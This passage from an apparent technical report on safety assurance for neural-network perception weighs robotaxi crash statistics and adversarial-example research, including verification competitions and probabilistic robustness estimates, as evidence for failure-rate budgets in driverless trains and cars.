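| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
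| All, including other types | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed far less often than human drivers. The robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

This is strong evidence that the cars crash less than the average driver on these roads. Underreporting is unlikely to explain the result. Waymo raises the human injury figures to allow for crashes not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, but if anything that omission favours the human drivers. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result does not show how the cars compare with careful drivers. Waymo also considers the distance too short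 to judge deaths separately. At the national rate in the RAND report, about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that the cars are no worse.

At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, the fleet has driven for 13.6 million hours, and three serious crashes correspond to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This rate is inside the SIL 2 band, but it is not a dangerous failure rate, because it includes crashes that other drivers caused.

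### From crashes back to perception errors

A low crash rate puts an upper limit only on the number of perception errors that end in a crash. Waymo's vehicles were in seven crashes with a reported pedestrian injury, so at most seven errors by the perception system led to one. The system could have overlooked pedestrians far more often. If other sensors, the driving software or the pedestrians themselves prevented an injury in 999 of 1,000 cases, seven crashes would be consistent with 7,000 dangerous misses. One camera network among several sensors could miss pedestrians much more often than that without affecting the crash figures.

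Crash types are only weak evidence of how often a given component fails. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car that brakes for a nonexistent obstacle may well be hit from behind, but a human driver can also hit one that has stopped for a good reason, and the totals do not separate the two. To estimate a component's error rate, engineers need the car's internal logs, for example to count how often the lidar detected a person that the camera network missed.

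Some dangerous behaviour does not appear in crash statistics. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. Such an incident could occur because the network missed the stop arm or because the driving software mishandled a correct detection. The risk budget would assign these causes to different components.

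### Updates and new surroundings

The school bus case also shows why old data lose value. Waymo said it had fully deployed its corrective software by 17 November 2025. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator began investigating a year later whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents occurred after the deployment date, according to The Machine Record. The fleet may have driven more in that period, so this does not prove that the update made things worse, but the developer's expectation that it would solve the problem was clearly not enough to rely on.

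Strictly, the count of failure-free hours restarts with every change to the software. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can shift a system's behaviour considerably. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each release. Its published totals suggest that the fleet drove almost four million miles a week in the spring of 2026. At that pace, about three and a half weeks without a serious crash could be enough to show that a new release's serious crash rate is below the human rate. The 275 million miles needed to show the same for deaths would take about 16 months, and few releases are likely to stay unchanged that long.

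Pooling can also hide a decline in safety. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious crashes up to the end of March, and the figure three months later was 95%. If the cars had been as dangerous as human drivers during those three months, they would have added about 11 serious crashes to the total, and the figure would have dropped to about 76%. But if Waymo's low crash rate had doubled, the expected increase would have been about half a crash, which is too small to detect.

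New surroundings change the operational profile even when the software stays the same. Waymo calculates the human rate of injury crashes as 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Its own rate varies much less, from 0.52 to 0.86 across its five areas, which is encouraging for similar cities. But this record provides little evidence about very different conditions, such as mountain roads in winter. The five areas get hardly any snow, the comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

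### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

Validation by driving usually covers only accidental hazards. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the scope of three automotive standards: ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers the shortcomings of equipment that works as designed, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers external threats. A test distance calculated under ISO 21448 therefore does not account for attacks.

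A long operating record without attacks does not rule out a much higher rate later. If a fleet drives 13.6 million hours without being attacked, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ attacks per hour, but only if the attack rate is constant. The rate could rise sharply if someone published a printed pattern that makes the cars overlook an obstacle. If imitators tried it 50 times in one week, 80% of the attempts succeeded, and the fleet drove 200,000 hours that week, the rate of dangerous events would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 900 times the bound.

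The record also cannot be used to estimate the attack success probability, because without attempts there are no successes or failures to count. Cars that resist every known pattern would have the same record as cars that fail on all of them. Failed attempts would be useful evidence, but an unnoticed one looks like an ordinary drive past an obstacle, and the operator would also need to know which method the attacker had used.

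## Whether adversarial examples add to the failure probability

Most images that an ordinary classifier gets right have an adversarial example close by. If nobody ever attacks the train, it is unclear whether these errors belong in its risk budget. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) list robustness to altered inputs as an important requirement for certification and do not limit it to systems that face an attacker. Other researchers argue that the requirement has no purpose without an attacker.

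### Probability and distance

The definition of the error rate answers part of the question. For inputs that vary continuously, the sum over the operational profile becomes an integral:

error rate = ∫ wrong(x) p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of the input x. A set of failing inputs adds to the error rate exactly the probability that an input in operation falls into that set. The formula has no distance term, so a failure does not count more for being close to an ordinary image.

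A system can be vulnerable to tiny changes at every input and still have an error rate of zero. As an artificial example, suppose that each input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the system is wrong on every fraction of two whole numbers, such as 1/2 or 37/100, and nowhere else. Every number has such fractions arbitrarily close to it, so an attacker can always cause an error with a tiny change. But a randomly drawn number has zero probability of being one of these fractions.

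The number of possible digital images is finite, so the network's failures on them always have some probability, however small. The dispute is therefore about how large that probability is in practice. Nobody can calculate it directly, because nobody knows p(x) for camera images.

### The case for leaving them out

In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a thesis whose main example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway, Romeo Valentin argues for leaving adversarial examples out of the failure probability. Training minimises the average error on examples drawn independently from one distribution, and statistical learning theory assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution. An attacker breaks this assumption by searching for an image on which the network fails. Valentin argues that if images in operation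 are independent draws from that distribution, adversarial examples will not occur naturally, or only with minimal likelihood, so developers need no defence against them unless they expect an adversary.

The argument is correct that nature does not search for the network's weak points. However, independence describes only how inputs are drawn and does not determine how much of the distribution consists of failures. An attacker could stage the scene with grey clothing and a low sun, which would break the independence assumption, but the same scene also occurs without an attacker for one obstacle in 1,000. The "minimal likelihood" is a separate assumption. It is plausible for a pattern tuned pixel by pixel, but much less so for a sticker, which can resemble ordinary dirt or damage.

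Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, take a middle position. They want testers to look for adversarial examples that are relatively likely to occur in use and to ignore the rest. They cite a study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would have taken 5,000 years of normal use to reveal. Fixing such bugs does little for reliability, and they expect the same of fixing adversarial examples that hardly ever occur. They exclude attackers from their research because a probability distribution over inputs is a poor model of what attackers will do.

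This criterion is right for accidental failures but hard to apply. Zhao and colleagues accept that testers may be able to estimate probabilities only for small regions of similar images, and suggest measuring how natural an image looks as a substitute within each region. That substitute is weak for adversarial examples, because an altered image can look natural even if no camera would ever record it.

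### From errors in noise to the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes the best case for a link between the two kinds of error. It starts with a linear model, which has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. It then considers a correctly classified image at a distance d from this boundary and adds random noise, changing each colour value independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ.

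Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push the image across it. However many pixels the image has, this part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. The model therefore errs on a share μ = Φ(−d/σ) of the noisy copies, and solving for d gives

distance to the nearest error = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal distribution with a share μ below it.

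Ford and colleagues give an example with a 1% error rate in noise of σ = 0.1, where colour values run from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, away. The noise changes every value a little, so its typical length is much greater, at σ√n, where n is the number of colour values. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so n is 3,072 and the typical length is 5.54. An attacker can thus cause an error with a change about 24 times smaller than random noise that causes one in only 1% of attempts. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already derived a gap proportional to √n for linear classifiers.

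The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the model improves. If the error rate in this noise fell from 1% to one in a billion, the distance would increase from 0.23 to 0.60, still about a ninth of the length of the noise. A model that hardly ever fails by accident can therefore still be easy to attack.

Developers can also use the formula in reverse to calculate a linear model's accidental error rate from its adversarial distance. The table shows this calculation for a distance of 0.23 and CIFAR-10-sized images.

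| Noise in operation (σ) | Typical length of the noise | Error rate in noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.02 | 1.1 | about 10⁻³¹ |

If one image counted as one demand, the errors at σ = 0.1 would use up the entire failure probability that SIL 2 allows. At σ = 0.02, they would be negligible at any SIL. Developers can therefore infer almost nothing about accidental failures from an adversarial distance until they have measured the disturbances that the camera encounters.

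### How far real networks follow the formula

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real image classifiers. For individual test images, they measured the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a search algorithm could find. For most images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the measurements were close to the formula's prediction. With noise of σ = 0.08 added to one picture of a panda, for example, the network classified 0.1% of the copies as a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

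Networks trained on adversarial examples fitted the formula less well. In one such network, for CIFAR-10, the nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicts. Another, for handwritten digits, became more robust to small changes but did not perform better in noise. A developer can therefore increase the adversarial distance without reducing the accidental error rate.

For any network, errors on noisy images imply that there are adversarial examples nearby. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a network errs on a share μ < 1/2 of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then at least half of these copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, this distance is about 0.23, whatever shape the decision boundary has. A risk budget would require the converse, that nearby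 adversarial examples imply errors in noise, but the example with the fractions shows that this is false in general.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) later measured how large the gap can be. They first looked for a small adversarial change to each image. Where they found one, they applied 2,000 random changes of up to two, five or ten times its size to the same image. The last three columns of the table give the share of these images on which at least one random change caused an error.

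| Test images | Vulnerable to attack | Noise up to 2 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50 network) | 94% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |

For a flat boundary at distance ε, Sutton and colleagues prove that a random change of size up to δ causes an error with a probability of at most

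½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, this limit is 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when the noise is five times the adversarial distance, and 10⁻⁷ when it is ten times. At 24 times, the ratio in Ford and colleagues' example, the limit is about 3%, which is consistent with their figure of 1%. The two studies are therefore compatible and differ mainly in the amount of noise.

The real networks made more errors in noise than this formula allows. At ten times the adversarial distance, 2,000 changes to each image should cause an error on no more than about 0.02% of the images if the boundary is flat, but errors were found on 41%. The boundaries may curve around the images, or the search may have missed the nearest errors. If only one of the 2,000 changes caused an error on each affected image, the average error rate would be only 2 × 10⁻⁴, but that is still twice what SIL 4 allows, so developers cannot assume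 that errors in noise are negligible.

Both studies rely mainly on random pixel noise, which is a poor model of weather and dirt. Ford and colleagues also tested other disturbances, and found that training on adversarial examples made a CIFAR-10 network worse in fog and low contrast. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 86% for an ordinary network. This supports Valentin's conclusion, because defending against attacks that never happen could make a train's neural network miss more people in fog.

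Another of their results supports the opposite conclusion. An ImageNet classifier trained with noise was 57% accurate on very noisy images, but only 10% accurate on the same images after the test set's publishers had compressed them into JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference, and nobody chose the compression to deceive the network. Small changes in normal operation can therefore cause many errors, at least in images that are already badly degraded.

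### Restricting the changes to realistic inputs

Researchers could more easily decide whether adversarial examples could occur by accident if they knew exactly which images were realistic. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) therefore introduces a task with artificial images. Each image shows a curve on a grid of 60 × 60 pixels, and the network has to determine whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a list of numbers and computes the correct answer. An image is realistic if the program could have drawn it.

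Kindermans and Staats trained a network on about 66 million of these images, roughly 55 times as many as in ImageNet's training set, and then attacked it in two ways. In the first attack, a search algorithm could alter the pixels directly. In the second, it could alter only the numbers that define the curve, so the result was always another realistic curve, and they recalculated the correct answer after each change.

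| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% |
| Small changes to the pixels | 12.86% |
| Most effective changes to the curve | 94.8% |

Restricting the changes to realistic curves removed over 90% of the adversarial errors. The remaining errors were mostly on difficult images, such as curves that barely touch or barely miss themselves. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) had similarly concluded that ordinary adversarial examples fall outside the set of realistic images, and that robustness within this set is essentially the same as performing well on new data.

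For this artificial task, the experiment nearly proves that adversarial examples should be left out of the failure probability. The program never draws most of the altered images, so they have zero probability in the operational profile and add nothing to the error rate. Errors on realistic curves have some probability, but a random test already includes them in its 1.25% error rate. The 5.2% error rate under the second attack applies only when someone chooses the curve.

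A second experiment shows that accuracy under attack depends heavily on which images are defined as "realistic". Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the training images, so that images with small pixel changes also belonged to the set the network had learned. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Noise training helped far less on ordinary photographs in experiments by Ford and colleagues. Kindermans and Staats also expect the method to get harder as images get larger, because the noise must cover far more possible changes.

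Unlike the clean drawings of curves, images from a camera on a train contain sensor noise, raindrops on the lens and compression artifacts, and nobody has a program that generates exactly the images the camera could record. The result for the curves makes it plausible that most finely tuned pixel changes never occur on a railway, but it gives no figure for those that do. A neural network for railways will also have been trained on a much smaller share of its possible inputs than the curve network was.

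### A separate share for disturbances

Pai suggests dealing with such disturbances by splitting the error rate in two:

total error rate = robustness part + remainder

The robustness part covers failures caused by disturbed or abnormal inputs, and the remainder covers errors on other new inputs. The split follows from Pai's view that failures under disturbances show that the operational profile is too narrow. Engineers of conventional aviation software similarly treat a lack of robustness as a gap in the requirements. Pai leaves the method for future work, but suggests expressing the robustness part in terms of the relative frequency of abnormal inputs that lead to failures.

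The sign detector at the airport could have a total miss rate of up to 0.124 per image. Suppose, with invented figures, that rain or dirt disturbs 5% of its images and the network misses the sign in 40% of these. The robustness part is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which leaves 0.104 for everything else, so the network may miss the sign in up to 10.9% of the other 95% of images. This calculation does not use the adversarial distance. The developers need to know how often each disturbance occurs and how often it makes the network fail, and they must not count the same errors twice if their ordinary test images already include rain and dirt.

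*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes measures that could supply the second of these figures. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes to an image that leave the network's output the same, and averaging it over the operational profile gives a value for the whole network. A value of 99.9% means that one random change in 1,000 alters the output. But the measure compares the output for the changed image with the network's output for the original, not with the correct answer. A network that misses a person both with and without rain counts as perfectly robust, so the measure can help to estimate the robustness part but cannot replace the total error rate.

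The result also depends on which random changes the developers choose. Pixel noise is easy to generate, but raindrops and scratches have shapes. A network may handle one kind of change well and fail on another. Pai's split is the most useful of these proposals for a safety case because it turns a general worry about robustness into quantities engineers can measure. The split does not cover adversarial examples that no natural disturbance would produce.

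### When someone chooses the change

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, deal with developers who do not know the distribution of disturbances. Instead of assuming one kind of noise, their method considers a whole set of possible distributions and looks for the one that causes the most errors. In tests on standard image collections, this gave lower robustness than the usual noise assumptions. They also prove how the estimates relate to one another. Expressed as error rates, the order is

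errors in one assumed kind of noise ≤ errors in the worst distribution considered ≤ errors under the worst possible change

The first inequality holds if the assumed noise belongs to the set. The last two quantities are equal if the set contains every distribution within the size limit, including those that always produce the same change. Such a distribution describes a successful attacker well, because the attacker finds a change that works and uses it every time.

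Both sides agree that adversarial examples matter once there is an attacker. Valentin treats them as negligible because natural inputs rarely include them, but an attacker makes them common. Ford and colleagues expect errors near ordinary images because networks fail in noise, and an attacker can go directly to the nearest error. Zhao likewise uses the share of changes that cause failure to assess safety, and the worst change to assess security. The adversarial distance matters in an attack because it determines how small a change can cause a failure, although the attacker still has to get that change in front of the camera.

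Developers should be careful about using the failure rate under the worst possible change as a cautious estimate of the accidental failure rate. A network that fails on one natural image in 1,000 might have an adversarial example within the chosen limit for 900 images in 1,000. Entering 0.9 in the budget as the probability of accidental failure would rule out almost any network, and would still not show how often anyone attacks it.

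## Attack algorithms and formal verification as measuring tools

A developer who expects attacks needs to know how small a change to the input can make the network fail, and an attack algorithm can measure this. If the algorithm finds a change of size 0.3 that makes the network miss an obstacle, the size of the smallest such change, called the adversarial distance, cannot be larger than 0.3. Every successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the adversarial distance. A formal proof gives a lower bound by showing that no change below a certain size alters the output.

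An upper bound on the distance is a risky basis for a safety argument, because a weak attack that misses the nearest error overestimates the distance and makes the network look more robust than it is.

### Measured distances

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) measured both bounds in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, as part of a risk assessment project at BAuA, the German Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. They found that several attacks in a popular software package were unsuitable for this purpose because they made the largest permitted change to the input even when a smaller one would have been enough to cause a misclassification.

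Their own algorithm changes the image by a tiny step in the direction that most increases the network's error and repeats this until the network's answer is wrong. They then ran another attack on the same image and kept the smaller of the two distances.

The lower bound comes from the CLEVER score, which estimates how quickly the network's scores can change near an image. It samples random points around the image, measures the slope at each, and extrapolates to the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. If the correct class leads by 2 points and no score difference changes by more than 10 points per unit of distance, the answer cannot change within a distance of 0.2. The CLEVER score is an estimate rather than a proof, because the sampling can miss a steeper slope. If it missed a slope of 20 in this example, the answer could change at a distance of 0.1.

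Siedel and colleagues tested 500 CIFAR-10 images on three networks: one with ordinary training, one trained on randomly altered images, and one trained on adversarial examples. The table shows average distances on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Measure of change | Distance found by attack | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Largest change to any value | 0.0052 | 0.0042 |
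| Ordinary | Length (root of summed squares) | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Ordinary | Sum of all changes | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Random alterations | Largest change to any value | 0.0102 | 0.0128 |
| Random alterations | Length | 0.305 | 0.161 |
| Random alterations | Sum of all changes | 7.67 | 2.25 |
| Adversarial examples | Length | 1.78 | 0.40 |

The gap between the bounds ranges from about a fifth of the attack distance to a factor of 20. In the fourth row, the supposed lower bound is higher than the upper bound, which cannot happen if both are correct. The CLEVER score was too high for 54% of the images in that test, and for 14% to 17% when measured by length. Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random alterations distorted the score, which relies on random samples. Computing the score took 19 to 32 hours for each network when measured by length.

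The attack distances are more trustworthy, but their average of 1.78 is not a strict upper bound. The attacks failed on 4% of the images for that network, and Siedel and colleagues assigned these images the largest distance found for any other image, though their true distances could be larger. The average also does not show the smallest distances, and an attacker would look for the images that have them.

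Measuring distance reveals differences that a pass or fail test misses. When the attack could change each value by at most 8/255, a common limit, it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and that of the network trained on random alterations to 1.4%. The two networks are almost equally bad by that test, but an attacker needs about twice as large a change to fool the second network. Both distances are very small. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the average distance for the ordinary network is only 1.3 of these levels.

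### How a verifier proves robustness

A reliable lower bound requires a verifier, a program that checks all permitted changes at once. It calculates the range of values for every unit in the network, layer by layer, starting from the range each pixel may take. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer.

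The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so the first attempt at a proof often fails. Suppose a tiny network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the verifier has to show that the result stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. Each term can reach 1, so adding their ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high. If the verifier considers negative and positive x separately, one of the terms is always zero, so the limit is 1 in both cases and the proof succeeds.

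Splitting the problem this way is called branch and bound. Each unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Good verifiers avoid most of them by calculating tighter ranges and choosing the splits well.

### What current verifiers can handle

The best neural-network verifiers now solve most of the problems in the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the required property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

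These totals include many small networks. The table gives the winner's results on three sets of problems.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Recognising indoor objects as the camera moves | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Classifying small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

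The α,β-CROWN team proposed the photograph task and left out the photographs that a simpler version of its method could verify, so the last figure understates how well the program does on randomly selected photographs. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and takes photographs of 150,528 values as input. It appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel.

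For a driverless train, the most relevant problems involve an object detector. The verifier has to show that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after any permitted change, which is close to showing that the train will not miss an obstacle. But the competition's detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller central network, and its input images are only 52 × 52 pixels. A distant person on the line could disappear at that resolution.

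Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly. A verifier proved that the answer stays correct for 66.0% of the images when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. With a limit of 8/255, a similar network reached 57.2% accuracy, and the verifier proved that the answer stays correct for only 35.5% of the images.

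Such figures can bound the success probability of a particular attack. The network with the 2/255 limit fails on 27.4% of the images, either without an attack or after a permitted change, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%. An attacker who can alter the digital image within the limit therefore gets a wrong answer on between 27.4% and 34.0% of the images, compared with 16.5% without an attack. This range is a much better basis for a risk calculation than a distance, but it applies only to this kind of attack.

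### The limits of a proof

A proof covers only the changes that someone chose to permit. Limits such as 2/255 are convenient for comparing networks, but they are not derived from railway conditions or an attacker's abilities. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a proof about small changes to all pixels does not cover it. The indoor camera problems use a more realistic type of change, but the movements they permit, for example a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis, are far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving train.

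Proofs also cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If each value may change by 0.1 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1, a proof for one image covers at most a fifth of the range of each value, and therefore at most 0.2ᵈ of the input space for an input with d values. That is 4% for two values, but about 10⁻²¹⁴⁷ for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Even proofs for a billion images would cover a negligible share. Volume is a poor measure of what matters in operation, because most of the input space is meaningless static. However, sensor noise alone can make two photographs of the same scene differ by more than the permitted change, and a proof for a test image then does not apply to the image the camera takes in operation.

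Verifiers can be wrong as well. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and another leading program had 94. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the network itself runs with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require programs to output proofs that others can check.

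### Adding up cells

To use robustness in a risk budget, engineers have to combine it with the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a way to do this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

error rate = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input in operation falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network is wrong on a random input from that cell. The following example uses four cells and invented figures.

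| Cell | Operational probability | Failure probability in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.01 | 0.00049 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00050 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.00131 |

The network fails on half the inputs in cell D, but the cell adds only 0.0005 to the error rate because such inputs are rare. The plain average of the four failure probabilities would be 0.128, almost 100 times the correct rate.

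Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a problem set by the railway company Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to assign points in a square to one of two classes. The points could stand for red and green signals. The calculation has four steps:

1. They find the smallest distance between two points of different classes, 0.004013, and choose cells with a slightly smaller width of 0.004. Points in the same cell should then belong to the same class. This gives 250 × 250 cells.
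2. They estimate each cell's operational probability by drawing a smooth curve through the density of the collected points.
3. They test the network on random points in each cell and count the errors. If a cell contains no collected points, they take the network's most frequent answer there as the correct one. If it contains points of both classes, they set its failure probability to 1.
4. They multiply and add.

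They also applied the method to two other artificial data sets, one with few points and one with many.

| Data | Error rate in an ordinary test | Error rate from the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Few points | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Many points | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The treatment of empty cells is a more likely reason for the lower figures than the networks' robustness, which is the explanation Dong and colleagues give. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong answer is assumed to be the correct label, so the cell counts as free of errors. In the table, the discrepancy is largest where the data are sparsest and most cells are empty, which fits this explanation. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the assumption is strong if the network performs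 very badly in some regions.

The stated uncertainty is also too small. For the Siemens problem, the 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Applying the published formula to the variance printed in the paper gives a bound of 0.88%, still only half the error rate in the ordinary test. The formula treats the errors in all cells as independent, although the operational probabilities all come from a single smooth curve.

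### Cells for images

With images, there are far too many cells to examine them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into eight or 16 numbers that describe its main features and estimate the operational profile from these. They then place cells around known images, test a random selection of the cells, and weight the results by operational probability.

On CIFAR-10, this method ranked a network trained on adversarial examples above an ordinary one, although the adversarially trained network had a higher error rate on unaltered test images (16.3% against 8.5%). This happened because the method tests each cell with random changes of up to 0.1 to every value, which the ordinary network handles badly. The ranking is right if the camera produces that much noise, but otherwise the ordinary network is the better choice.

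Formal proofs could in principle replace the random tests inside a cell. If a verifier proves that part of a cell is safe, engineers can count the rest as failures to be cautious. (Dong and colleagues give the proved share as the failure probability, but they must mean the unproved share.) This works with two input values, where a proof that covers half the cell's width in each direction leaves 75% of the cell unproved. With 3,072 values, the same proof leaves practically the whole cell unproved. The CIFAR-10 cells extend 0.1 from the centre, whereas the largest limit for the competition's specially trained CIFAR-10 networks is 8/255, or about 0.03. At present, these proofs would therefore add almost nothing to the estimate.

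### Searching for rare failures and correcting the count

If a network fails once in 50,000 obstacles, random testing wastes nearly all its effort on successes. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, in which failures are more common than in the operational profile p, and then corrects for the bias:

error rate ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ wrong(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The N inputs xᵢ come from q. The weight p(x)/q(x) is small for inputs that the search produces more often than normal operation does.

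Suppose one obstacle in 10,000 appears in heavy snow, and the testers make half of their 2,000 test images snowy. The network misses 200 of the 1,000 obstacles in snow and none of the others. The raw miss rate is 10%, but each miss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The corrected estimate is 200 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Ordinary testing would need 50,000 obstacles on average to find one miss.

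The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. A single miss without snow would have a weight of about 2 and add 0.001 to the estimate, making it 51 times as large. Since the testers tried only 1,000 obstacles without snow, they can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate there is below about 0.003, which is 150 times their estimate for the whole system. Importance sampling therefore produces a low estimate of the error rate with few tests, but supporting that estimate with a confidence bound still requires extensive testing in normal conditions or other evidence about them.

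In a 2016 study cited by *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020), engineers used importance sampling to speed up the evaluation of automated cars changing lanes. A lane change can be described with only a few numbers. Finding a good sampling distribution q is much harder for images, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) reject importance sampling in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* because it works poorly with many input values.

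Multi-level splitting approaches the failures in stages. A score measures how close the network is to a wrong answer, for example by the gap between its outputs for the correct class and the most likely wrong class. The program draws random inputs, keeps the 10% closest to failure, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting any of them get further from failure than the 10% cutoff. It repeats this with each new group until enough of the inputs are failures. The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage and the share of failures in the final group. If the program goes through eight stages of 10% and then finds that 40% of the remaining inputs fail, the estimate is 0.1⁸ × 0.4 = 4 × 10⁻⁹.

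Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already settled 500 questions about the network, and counterexamples existed for 172 of them. Multi-level splitting found a counterexample in all 172 cases, typically in about three seconds. Ordinary random sampling took about three minutes per question and missed eight of the rarest cases, even with ten billion samples. Multi-level splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, and its results agreed with those of random sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare.

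For images, the method gives the probability that a random change to a given image causes an error. This probability corresponds to λᵢ in the cell model, and Dong and colleagues use the method to estimate it. Webb and colleagues warn that the method may be unsuitable when there is an adversary, because the nearest counterexample can lie in a region so small that random changes almost never reach it.

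### Stress testing without a correction

Other searches look for the most likely failure but do not estimate the overall probability of failure. For example, a program might stress-test a car's perception by adding missed detections and position errors to a simulation until the motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path, causes a crash. The program favors errors that the sensors often make, so it finds realistic failures that engineers can study and fix.

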